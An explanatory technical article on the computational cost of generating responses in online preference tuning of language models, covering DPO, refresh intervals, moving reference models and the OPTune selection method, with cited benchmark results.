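# Cutting the cost of generating training data in online preference tuning of language models

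## How online preference tuning works and where its time goes

Online preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses that the model itself has just written. To build a chat assistant, developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They then train it on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and finally tune it on preferences. Preferences are useful because many people who could not write an excellent answer can still tell which of two answers is better. The wider family of methods is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

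Online preference tuning generates new responses throughout training. Models trained this way have generally been better than models trained on a fixed collection of comparisons, but generating the responses takes most of the computing time. Developers can reduce this time by generating in large batches, rewriting only some of the responses, generating and training at the same time, using each response more than once, or sampling faster. Most of these methods also change the data the model learns from, so a faster run may produce a worse model.

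### One round, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy. A second language model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for better responses. It replaces human judges, who could not read tens of thousands of new responses in every round.

Developers train the reward model beforehand, on pairs of responses that people have compared. The usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice: the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response that people preferred, y⁻ for the other one, and R for the score. The loss for one pair, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is

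−log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the preferred response scores 1.8 and the other 0.6, the gap of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that a person would prefer the first, and the loss is 0.26.

With the reward model in hand, tuning proceeds in rounds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, describe one round of online tuning like this:

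1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores both.
3. The higher-scoring response becomes the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. Together they form a preference pair.
4. The developer updates the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

Some developers sample more than two responses and pair the best with the worst. Either way, the pair records only which response was better, not by how much. Chen and colleagues consider this a loss of information.

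The fourth step needs a loss of its own. Developers want a policy that earns high scores but stays fairly close to where it started, because the reward model is accurate only on text of the kind it has learned from. They write this as an objective:

maximize E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy usually saved at the end of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution is from the reference model's, and the constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

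Classic RLHF maximizes this objective by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. The objective has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(R/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this solution expresses a response's score through probabilities. R(x, y) equals β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody could compute that extra term in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

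−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is a large negative number for all but very short responses. Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen response −120 and the rejected one −110, and after some training the policy gives them −118 and −113. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, a difference of 5. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474.

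Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so both changes were zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.693. The loss has fallen even though the policy still gives the rejected response the higher log-probability (−113 against −118), because DPO measures change relative to the reference model. The gradient for each pair is scaled by a weight, which was 0.5 at the start and is now σ(−0.5) = 0.378, so a pair influences the policy less as its loss falls.

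According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), some methods keep the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, and others switch to the policy from the previous round. Chen and colleagues switch, so in their runs the loss on every pair starts each round at 0.693 again.

### Offline, online and on-policy

DPO began as an offline method, which trains on a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues considered it an advantage that the policy doesn't need to generate responses during training. Online DPO gives up that advantage because the responses in a fixed dataset come from another model or an early version of the policy. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), this mismatch can reinforce undesirable behaviors already present in the model that wrote the responses.

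Training is online when the policy generates the responses during training, and on-policy when they come from exactly the current policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep one copy of the model for training and another for generating, and sync the generating copy with the training copy every s updates, where s is the refresh interval. At s = 1, every response comes from the latest policy. If s is infinite, the generating copy never changes and training is offline. They call the settings in between semi-online, and tried s = 5, 10 and 100. At s = 10, the staleness of the responses, meaning their age when used, ranges from zero to nine updates.

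Authors use the word "online" loosely, so the refresh interval is more informative than the label. Chen and colleagues call their baseline fully online, but each of its rounds covers all 48,000 prompts in the training set, so the last updates of a round use responses that are almost a whole round old. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* notes in a footnote that most methods of this kind are "only partially online". Few insist on strict on-policy training because it is slow. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that practical systems are built on the assumption that nearly on-policy data is good enough.

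Two other algorithms appear throughout the literature on generation cost. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older of the two, trains a second network to predict the expected reward at each token. It makes tokens more probable where the result was higher than predicted and less probable where it was lower, and it limits how much one batch can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

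Unlike PPO and GRPO, online DPO learns from the contrast between the two responses in a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the DPO loss does not depend on how the responses were generated, whereas PPO and GRPO are on-policy by design and PPO needs a correction for older data. However, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. All three algorithms need a steady supply of new responses, so measurements of generation time under PPO or GRPO are also informative about online DPO.

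### Why generation is slow

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on all those before it, so a 512-token response takes 512 sequential passes through the model. In scoring and training, the response already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) formally derives that the number of sequential steps grows in proportion to response length in generation, but not in scoring or training.

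Each of those passes also uses the hardware inefficiently. To produce a token, the GPU (the type of processor that runs these models) has to read every weight of the model from memory, and it does little arithmetic with each one. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 14 gigabytes. A single Nvidia A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 7 milliseconds for one pass and about 3.6 seconds for 512 passes, no matter how fast it does arithmetic. *OPPO* (2025), a study of PPO training, found GPU utilization below 40% during generation.

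The obvious remedy is to generate many responses at once, since the GPUs can then read the weights once for all of them. But memory limits how many responses they can handle. To avoid repeating work, the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token of every response in a key-value cache. The cache grows as the responses get longer, and Chen and colleagues note that it hinders the use of large batches. In many set-ups, the GPUs must also hold the policy's gradients and other training data, which leaves less room for the cache.

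Uneven response lengths make generation less efficient. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the median response in a million real chat conversations was 378 tokens long, while 5% of responses had 1,373 tokens or more. When a round has to wait for all its responses, the GPUs end up working on only a few long ones. At one moment in their measurements, one copy of the model was generating 24 responses at a combined 1,453 tokens per second, while another had one response left and generated 103 tokens per second. That response grew less than twice as fast as each of the 24, on hardware that could have produced fourteen times as much text.

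The last cause is software. Training libraries are designed to process complete sequences and compute gradients, so they are slow at generating text one token at a time. Developers therefore tend to generate text with a separate inference engine, a program built for serving models to users. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, trained on 32 GPUs and generated on 8 others with an engine called vLLM. This is faster, but it requires keeping two copies of the policy synchronized. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the copies may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical.

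### Measured shares of training time

Chen and colleagues timed online DPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with eight A100 GPUs and responses of up to 512 tokens. Generation took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. They had tuned the batch sizes for generation and training to the hardware, so poorly chosen batch sizes do not explain the imbalance.

Newer measurements on faster machines are similar. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, ran GRPO on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, 32 recent Nvidia GPUs and vLLM for generation. Generation took 133.6 of the 185.3 seconds in a training step when they started from a model that already reasoned at length, and 100.0 of 151.2 seconds when they started from a model without that training. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026)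 gives a profile for a smaller model, also on mathematics.

| Source | Training run | Generation | Training | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Online DPO, 7B, chat | 71.8% | 28.1% | 0.1% |
| Iso and colleagues | GRPO, 8B reasoning model, mathematics | 72.1% | 16.9% | 11.0% |
| Iso and colleagues | GRPO, 8B base model, mathematics | 66.1% | 20.7% | 13.2% |
| *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* | GRPO, 4B, mathematics | 72.9% | 12.7% | 14.4% |

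The agreement is a little misleading because these runs differ in algorithm, task, hardware and response length. Mathematical reasoning tends to produce longer texts than chat, which raises generation's share of the time, while better engines lower it. The closest modern counterpart to the 2024 figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who report that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF with chat data.

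The share can differ from 70%, though. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with short, production-style responses and 58% on a variant with long reasoning, and they cite earlier studies that found 85% and more than 90%. The share can also change within a run. In Iso and colleagues' second setting, generation time rose sharply over the first hundred or so steps as the model's answers grew longer.

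Chen and colleagues' figure for scoring looks low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks down a PPO step for a 70-billion-parameter model and allots the reward model 5 to 8 of the 50 to 75 seconds, roughly a tenth. How the time outside generation divides between scoring and training makes little difference to how much time faster generation can save.

### How much cheaper generation can save

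Call the generation share g and set the time of one round to 1. Generation then takes g and everything else takes 1 − g. If some method makes generation k times cheaper and leaves the rest alone, the round takes (1 − g) + g/k, and the speed-up is

1 / ( (1 − g) + g/k )

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing about speeding up one part of a process. With Chen and colleagues' g of 0.718, halving generation time makes a round 1.56 times faster. If generation took no time (infinite k), a round would be 1/0.282, or about 3.5, times faster, which is the limit on that set-up for any method that speeds up only generation.

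| Generation share g | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| 0.718 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.55 |
| 0.90 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 10.0 |

The formula closely matches measurements. Iso and colleagues, who use a bound of the same form, made generation 1.77 times faster in the run where it originally took 66% of the time. The formula predicts an overall speed-up of 1.40, and they measured 1.41. It also reproduces the speed-ups of 1.27 and 1.56 that Chen and colleagues report for rewriting only 70% and 50% of the responses, respectively.

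Time saved on generation shortens the whole run by the same amount only if the stages run one after another and the number of rounds stays the same. A system that generates and trains simultaneously hides part of the generation time behind training instead of removing it. If the policy learns less from responses that are faster to generate, and so needs 50% more rounds, a 1.5-times speed-up per round saves no time overall. Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a given level of quality. Few papers report enough to calculate this. Of the 80 methods Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 showed a gain both in the resources used to produce responses and in the amount of generation needed for learning.

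### Three meanings of "efficient"

Papers in this field use "efficient" to mean different things: that a method needs less computing time, fewer responses, or fewer preference labels.

Computing time is the most direct measure. It can mean either elapsed time or GPU-hours, which count every GPU for as long as the job occupies it. A developer who adds a second group of GPUs for generation may finish sooner but pay for more GPU-hours.

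The number of responses is easier to compare across machines than time and often serves as a stand-in for it. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generation time grew in proportion to the number of responses only once the batch had passed a certain size. Below that size, the GPUs have spare capacity, so dropping some responses saves little time. The saving also depends on which responses are dropped, because a round cannot finish until its longest remaining response is complete. Faster sampling saves time without reducing the number of responses.

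Labels, the judgements about which response is better, are expensive when people supply them. A separate line of work, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) classes as active learning, tries to choose the comparisons most worth labelling. Such a method might generate eight responses to a prompt to find one informative pair, which would save labels but waste computing time. When a reward model does the judging, saving computing time matters more than saving labels. In Chen and colleagues' profile, eliminating all labelling would have shortened training by a thousandth.

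## Generating responses in a few large batches

A developer can cut the cost of generation by producing the same number of responses in larger batches. In strict on-policy training (s = 1), each update has to wait for the longest response in its batch, and the next batch has to wait for the update. With a longer refresh interval, the generating copy can produce all the responses for s updates at once. Developers hope that the policy changes so little in ten or even a hundred updates that the older responses are almost as useful as new ones.

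### The schedule

The table shows a run of 1,000 updates with 64 prompts per update, the batch size that Lanchantin and colleagues used on mathematics problems.

| Refresh interval s | Batches of responses | Prompts per batch | Staleness in updates | Average staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 640 | 0 to 9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 6,400 | 0 to 99 | 49.5 |
| ∞ (offline) | 1 | 64,000 | 0 to 999 | 499.5 |

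Every run covers 64,000 prompts in total, so the number of responses is the same in each row and only the timing differs. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a common version, which many authors call iterative DPO, that divides the prompts into K equal subsets and runs one round on each. The paper gives training efficiency as the reason.

Most of the efficiency comes from the uneven lengths of responses. Suppose that each prompt gets two responses, the GPUs can write 128 responses at once, and a response has 500 tokens on average, but the longest of any 128 has 2,000. At s = 1, each update needs 128 responses, which take 2,000 passes through the model, so ten updates take 20,000. At s = 10, the inference engine has 1,280 responses to write and can start a new one whenever another ends. These responses contain 640,000 tokens in total, which take 5,000 passes at 128 tokens per pass, plus at most 2,000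 more while the last long responses finish. Generation then needs about a third as many passes as at s = 1. At s = 100 it needs about a quarter, which is close to the minimum in this example.

The time saved is somewhat smaller, because a pass with few responses is faster than a full one. Still, the example suggests that a fairly short interval gives most of the benefit.

Large batches are also easier to spread over many machines, because the responses don't depend on each other. A developer with spare GPUs can use them to finish a batch of 12,800 responses much sooner, but a batch of 128 is too small to benefit much. Adding GPUs shortens the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the GPU-hours.

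Large batches cannot eliminate the time it takes to generate responses one token at a time. Chen and colleagues generated each round's responses in one large batch, but generation still took most of their training time.

### Tests with different refresh intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, directly tested how much a longer interval reduces quality. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Some runs used math problems, and others used prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT.

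For mathematics, a program compared each response's final answer with the known answer. Each preference pair combined a randomly chosen correct response with a randomly chosen incorrect one. The run skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, since they could not form a pair. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

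They evaluated the mathematics runs on Math500, a set of 500 problems, and averaged accuracy over 50 attempts at each. For chat they used AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the responses against those of a baseline model. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o served as judges. The AlpacaEval figures correct for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
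|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| s = 100 | 58.9 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| s = 5 | not tested | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

On mathematics, the model that received new responses every 100 updates (s = 100) did as well as the one that received them at every update. The score at s = 10 is slightly lower than both. Staleness would not explain a lower score at s = 10 than at s = 100, so the difference is probably noise, as the standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points. A larger test set gave similar results with smaller standard errors: 36.4% offline, 39.3% at s = 100 and 39.6% fully online. These errors reflect only the randomness in sampling answers,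 and scores might vary more between repeated training runs.

On mathematics, some of the five-point gap between the offline run and the semi-online and online runs may come from the reference model instead of the fresher responses. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model together with the generating copy in the semi-online and online runs, but kept it fixed in the offline run. The chat runs don't have this problem, since the reference model stayed fixed in all of them, and the gap there was much larger.

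Chat also gives the clearest sign that a longer interval can cost something. In three of the four chat columns, the model trained at s = 10 came within two points of the online one. In the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it scored 43.0 against 50.4, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Shortening the interval to five updates closed nearly all of that gap. It is hard to know what to make of this, because GPT-4-1106 found almost no difference between the same two models on the same benchmark. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online performance as similar, which is fair for most of their results but not for this one. (Win rates also miss side effects of these runs, such as longer and less varied responses.)

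At s = 100, training on chat was too unstable to use. Those runs had only 1,000 prompts and used 32 per update, so 100 updates made about three passes over the prompt set without a refresh. But staleness may not be the only cause. Compared with the mathematics runs, the chat runs had a fixed reference model, a penalty on drift (β) ten times smaller, and a different setting in the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the optimizer setting affects how often DPO training collapses, and they attribute the instability at s = 100 to their chat settings. Better settings might have allowed a longer interval.

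Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure how much time the longer intervals saved. They expect a speed-up because the generating copy can work through all the prompts of an interval in parallel, possibly while training continues, and they expect it to grow with s and depend on the implementation. Their results do support the claim that moderately stale responses are good enough.

### Moving the reference model along with the data

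The choice of reference model starts to matter when the training data is refreshed only a few times. In offline training, the reference model is normally the model that generated the responses. This is convenient because preference pairs are most informative about responses that the model that generated the pairs was likely to produce. Once the policy generates new data, a fixed reference model no longer matches the data's source.

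Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, argue that the reference model should always be the model that generated the current data. Their method works with any number of batches. At each refresh, the current policy generates the next batch and becomes the new reference model, and training continues with the usual DPO loss. The KL penalty in the objective then measures how far the policy has moved since the last refresh rather than since supervised fine-tuning.

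They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with 10,000 prompts per task. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful answers (Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset). The total number of preference pairs stayed the same however many batches they used. With two batches, the refresh interval was 300 updates for summaries and 75 for helpful answers. The win rates below are against reference texts written by people, averaged over three training runs.

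| Method | Batches | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| On-policy DPO, fixed reference model | one per update | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| On-policy BPO | one per update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

With a single refresh in the middle of training, BPO matched or beat ordinary DPO with new responses at every update, at least within the spread between runs. This is probably the most striking result in favor of using very few batches. But BPO did better still when it refreshed at every update (last row), so using two batches gave about half of the possible improvement on summaries and about 60% on helpful answers.

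Part of BPO's advantage may have a simpler explanation. If the exact solution of one round becomes the reference model for the next, the multiplications by exp(R/β) accumulate, and after n rounds the target is

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_sft(y|x) · exp( n · R(x, y) / β )

where π_sft is the supervised fine-tuned model. Two full rounds with β = 0.1 have the same target as one round with β = 0.05. Real rounds stop well short of the exact solution, but the direction is clear: moving the reference model weakens the overall penalty on drift, and a policy with a weaker penalty can reach higher scores. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method, so their comparison does not show whether ordinary online DPO with a smaller β would have caught up.

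The BPO experiments did rule out another explanation, that BPO does better because its reference model is better. On-policy DPO still did worse than BPO when given a fixed reference model that BPO had already trained to a 91.5% win rate on summaries.

A moving reference model can make training unstable. When Xu and colleagues refreshed often and trained a single LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay frozen), performance dropped sharply early in the run. Using a running average of the policy as the reference model did not help. Training five adapters and merging them afterwards did help, and they used five adapters for all the methods they compared. A run with two batches may need this remedy less, since the instability appeared with frequent refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics, where online DPO was more likely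 to collapse into very short responses if the reference model stayed fixed. Whether to move the reference model seems to depend on the task and the rest of the set-up.

The evaluation is the weakest part of the BPO experiments. The same reward model labelled the preference pairs and determined the final win rates. If that model overrates some kind of response, a policy can learn to produce it, and the same error will then raise the policy's win rate. Methods that optimize hardest benefit most from this, and BPO is likely to be one of them because its overall penalty is weaker. Meta's chat results are more convincing on this point because the judges were not the reward model used in training.

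Updating the reference model also carries mistakes forward, because whatever the policy learns from wrong labels in one round becomes part of the next round's reference model. As a compromise, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) proposes using a weighted merger of the current policy and earlier ones as the reference model for each new round. Its experiments run for three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter model, with some preference labels flipped at random to imitate errors. Again, though, the same reward model both labels the pairs and scores the results.

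### How many rounds are enough

If a few large batches are good enough, a developer still has to decide how many to use, and more is not always better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on the narrow task of putting another model's internal activity into words. The first few rounds improved the model a lot and later rounds much less, while the model increasingly repeated itself within its outputs. The paper therefore chose the model that did best on validation data rather than automatically taking the one from the last round.

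*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several iterative methods, including INPO, an earlier method that looks for a policy whose responses no other policy's responses would beat. In a six-round run, INPO's score on one version of AlpacaEval peaked at 54.0 but had fallen to 45.6 by the end. Stopping at the peak would have given a higher-scoring model in fewer rounds.

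The same work also shows that the number of rounds is a poor guide to how much computation is needed. A new method, DENPO, did better on all four measures after two rounds and 320,000 responses than two competing methods did after three rounds, using 480,000 and 960,000 responses. In the run with complete compute records, DENPO's two rounds also took fewer GPU-hours than three rounds of the more compute-intensive competitor. Because DENPO changes the training method as well as the schedule, this comparison is not evidence for any particular refresh interval, but it is one of the few that report both quality and measured computing time.

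The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes an offline round of DPO followed by two online rounds. In each online round, the latest model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected a pair from them. Because the batch stayed fixed for the whole round, the developers could compute the reference model's log-probabilities for every response once, before training began, and store them. They then didn't need to keep the reference model in GPU memory.

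Liquid AI generated responses in only one round for LFM2, its family of small models designed to run on devices such as phones. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the supervised fine-tuned model wrote five responses for each of about a million conversations. A panel of language models scored these together with responses from existing datasets, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair. When scores were tied, the developers preferred the model's own responses, to keep the data close to what the policy would write. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering. Training went through them twice in batches of 2,048, or roughly 680 updates without generating new responses. The report presents this as a trade-off between the model's capabilities and the speed of iteration.

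Single-round training remains common in research as well. *MINT* (2026) describes an algorithm that can generate new responses over several rounds, but all its experiments use one round, with the model that wrote the responses as the reference model.

The French company Mistral has moved in the other direction. Its paper *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared offline and online DPO on two audio chat models. In the online version, the current policy wrote two responses to each example. A language model judged the answers ten times, giving each a grade from 0 to 5 and deciding whether it was helpful.

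| Model | Training | Helpful answers | Grade (0–5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini | Supervised only | 83.5% | 3.92 | 6.77% |
| Voxtral Mini | Offline DPO | 84.9% | 3.92 | 6.78% |
| Voxtral Mini | Online DPO | 85.6% | 4.08 | 6.79% |
| Voxtral Small | Supervised only | 86.6% | 4.16 | 6.31% |
| Voxtral Small | Offline DPO | 87.3% | 4.19 | 6.32% |
| Voxtral Small | Online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 | 6.50% |

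The differences in helpfulness are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from about 1 to 4 points. The grades are better evidence. Online DPO raised them by 0.16 and 0.22 over supervised training, with standard deviations of 0.07 or less, while offline DPO barely changed them. Mistral released the online version of the smaller model but kept the supervised version of the larger one, because online DPO had made the larger model slightly worse at transcribing short English recordings. *Voxtral* compares only the two extremes, so a schedule with two or three refreshes might have done as well as the online one.

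Mistral used online DPO again for its next family of small text models. In Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues' *Ministral 3* (2026), the current policy again generates two responses per example, and the loss weights each by the probability that it is the better one, which preserves some of the information that an ordinary preference pair discards. They report that online training matched human preferences significantly better than both supervised training and offline DPO, but give no figures for that comparison. Among the reasoning versions of the models, online DPO clearly improved chat benchmark scores at 14 and 8 billion parameters but not at 3 billion.

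*Ministral 3* also gives a practical reason for frequent refreshes. Language models sometimes loop, repeating the same text until they reach the length limit. The developers automatically marked such responses as rejected and found online training particularly important for getting rid of this behavior. A fixed dataset contains only loops produced by the model that generated it. If the policy starts to loop in a new way halfway through a long refresh interval, the training data will contain no examples of it until the next refresh.

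## Regenerating responses only for selected prompts

A developer can regenerate responses more often for some prompts than for others, rather than use one long refresh interval for all of them. If the policy already answers a prompt well, it may learn little from another pair of responses to that prompt. Generating new responses only for prompts where the answers are still improving would then save generation time with little loss of quality.

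To save generation, the developer has to pick the prompts before seeing the new responses. Gholipour and colleagues point out that generating first and selecting afterwards mainly shortens training, because the responses have already been generated. The developer therefore has to predict a prompt's value from evidence that takes less compute to obtain. OPTune uses the scores of the prompt's previous responses, DOTA uses new responses to similar prompts, and MetaAPO uses the policy's agreement with an existing preference pair.

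### OPTune: rewriting the lowest-scoring responses

OPTune, the method of Chen and colleagues, works like this:

1. In round 0, the policy writes two responses to every prompt, and the developer trains it on all the pairs.
2. The developer ranks the prompts by the reward-model scores of their responses.
3. The policy writes two new responses to each prompt in the lowest-ranked fraction ρ, the regeneration fraction. All other prompts keep their old pairs.
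4. The developer trains the policy on old and new pairs together, then returns to step 2.

The training loss is the DPO loss multiplied by an extra factor:

σ( β₂ · [ R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ] ) · (DPO loss)

The factor is a fixed weight for each pair, and it grows with the gap between the two scores. This restores some of the information a plain preference pair discards. Since the gap is never negative, the weight lies between 0.5 and 1, so no pair can count more than twice as much as another. With β₂ = 1, the weight is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would agree with the label. With β₂ = 0, every weight is 0.5 and the loss is ordinary DPO, apart from a constant factor.

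Here is one round with six invented prompts, ρ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1. The ranking uses the score of the chosen response.

| Prompt | Old scores (chosen, rejected) | Action | New scores | Gap in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8, −1.0 | rewrite | 0.6, −0.9 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3, −0.5 | rewrite | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.9, 0.2 | rewrite | 0.7, −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| D | 1.6, −0.4 | keep | – | 2.0 | 0.88 |
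| E | 2.0, 1.7 | keep | – | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| F | 2.4, 1.9 | keep | – | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The policy generates 6 responses instead of 12 but still trains on 6 pairs. Every pair starts the round with the same unweighted loss, so at first the pairs' losses differ only by their weights, and D counts about 1.5 times as much as E. For prompt C, the new chosen response scores lower than the old one, but OPTune replaces the old pair anyway. In the next round A, B and C are again the lowest three, so D, E and F keep the same pairs for a third round of training.

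### Why choose the lowest scores?

Chen and colleagues based this rule on how scores changed between rounds. They split the prompts into two halves by the score of the chosen response and compared how much each half improved in the following round. In one round, the lower-scoring half produced 68.6% of the total gain, 1.37 times the roughly 50% that a random half would produce on average. They concluded that low-scoring prompts have more room to improve.

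Luck could produce the same split. The policy samples its responses at random, so some prompts land in the lower half because of two unusually bad draws. Their scores tend to rise at the next draw even if the policy has learned nothing. Suppose training raises every prompt's score by 1 point, and drawing new responses adds another 0.37 points in the lower half and subtracts 0.37 in the upper half. The lower half then accounts for 1.37 of every 2 points gained, or 68.5%, although the policy improved equally on both halves. Replacing unlucky responses still improves the training data, but the split is weaker evidence than it seems that the policy has more to learn from prompts in the lower half.

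Comparing scores across prompts is also risky because the reward model learns only from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the model's training loss unchanged, so training doesn't make a 0.9 for a poem comparable to a 0.9 for tax advice. If a prompt gets low scores whatever the response, OPTune will regenerate its responses in every round.

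The scores of kept pairs also become outdated as the policy changes. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects problems for reinforcement learning by filtering them by their past results and then checking the selection in a second stage. Most of the mathematics problems that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy for the model. The paper concludes that past results alone are unreliable for filtering.

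The case for weighting pairs by their gap is somewhat better. Chen and colleagues found that, at the same ρ, the weighted loss reached a given win score sooner than ordinary DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) supports the underlying idea, reporting that pairs with a small gap trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly even when both responses scored well above average. However, choosing the most extreme pair was not the best strategy either. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) does the opposite of OPTune. It gives more weight to pairs with small gaps, on the grounds that they are informative, and less to pairs with large gaps, to prevent overconfidence. Which approach is better may depend on how often the reward model mislabels close pairs.

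### Results against random selection

Chen and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr-7B and used 48,000 prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. After a shared round 0 that generated responses for every prompt, they ran three more rounds for each of ρ = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They also ran versions that regenerated responses for the same share of prompts, chosen at random, and kept the old pairs for the rest. This baseline is the most informative because it separates the effect of OPTune's ranking from the effect of generating less.

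The table shows the models after the last round. All except the offline model were trained with the weighted loss. The benchmark average covers common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (length-corrected) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO (Zephyr-7B-beta) | 13.20 | 56.63 |
| Full regeneration (ρ = 1) | 15.43 | 56.82 |
| OPTune, ρ = 0.7 | 16.45 | 57.65 |
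| Random, ρ = 0.7 | 15.39 | 57.27 |
| OPTune, ρ = 0.5 | 15.63 | 56.91 |
| Random, ρ = 0.5 | 15.28 | 57.31 |

OPTune at ρ = 0.7 has the best score in both columns. But AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and at a win rate of about 15% the standard error of a single score is roughly 1.3 points if each comparison is a win or loss. The largest gap between OPTune and random selection is 1.06 points. At ρ = 0.5 the gap is 0.35 points, and random selection beats OPTune on the benchmarks by 0.40 points, mostly because of the mathematics scores.

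The most useful result may be the score of 15.28 for regenerating a random half of the responses (ρ = 0.5), which is only 0.15 points below full regeneration. Chen and colleagues write that randomly reusing half the responses clearly reduced quality in preliminary experiments, but the AlpacaEval scores don't show a clear drop. Their main evidence for the ranking comes from another test, in which GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts from the LIMA test set and OPTune did better than random selection at the same ρ. More generally, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little advantage in actively selecting pairs for online DPO.

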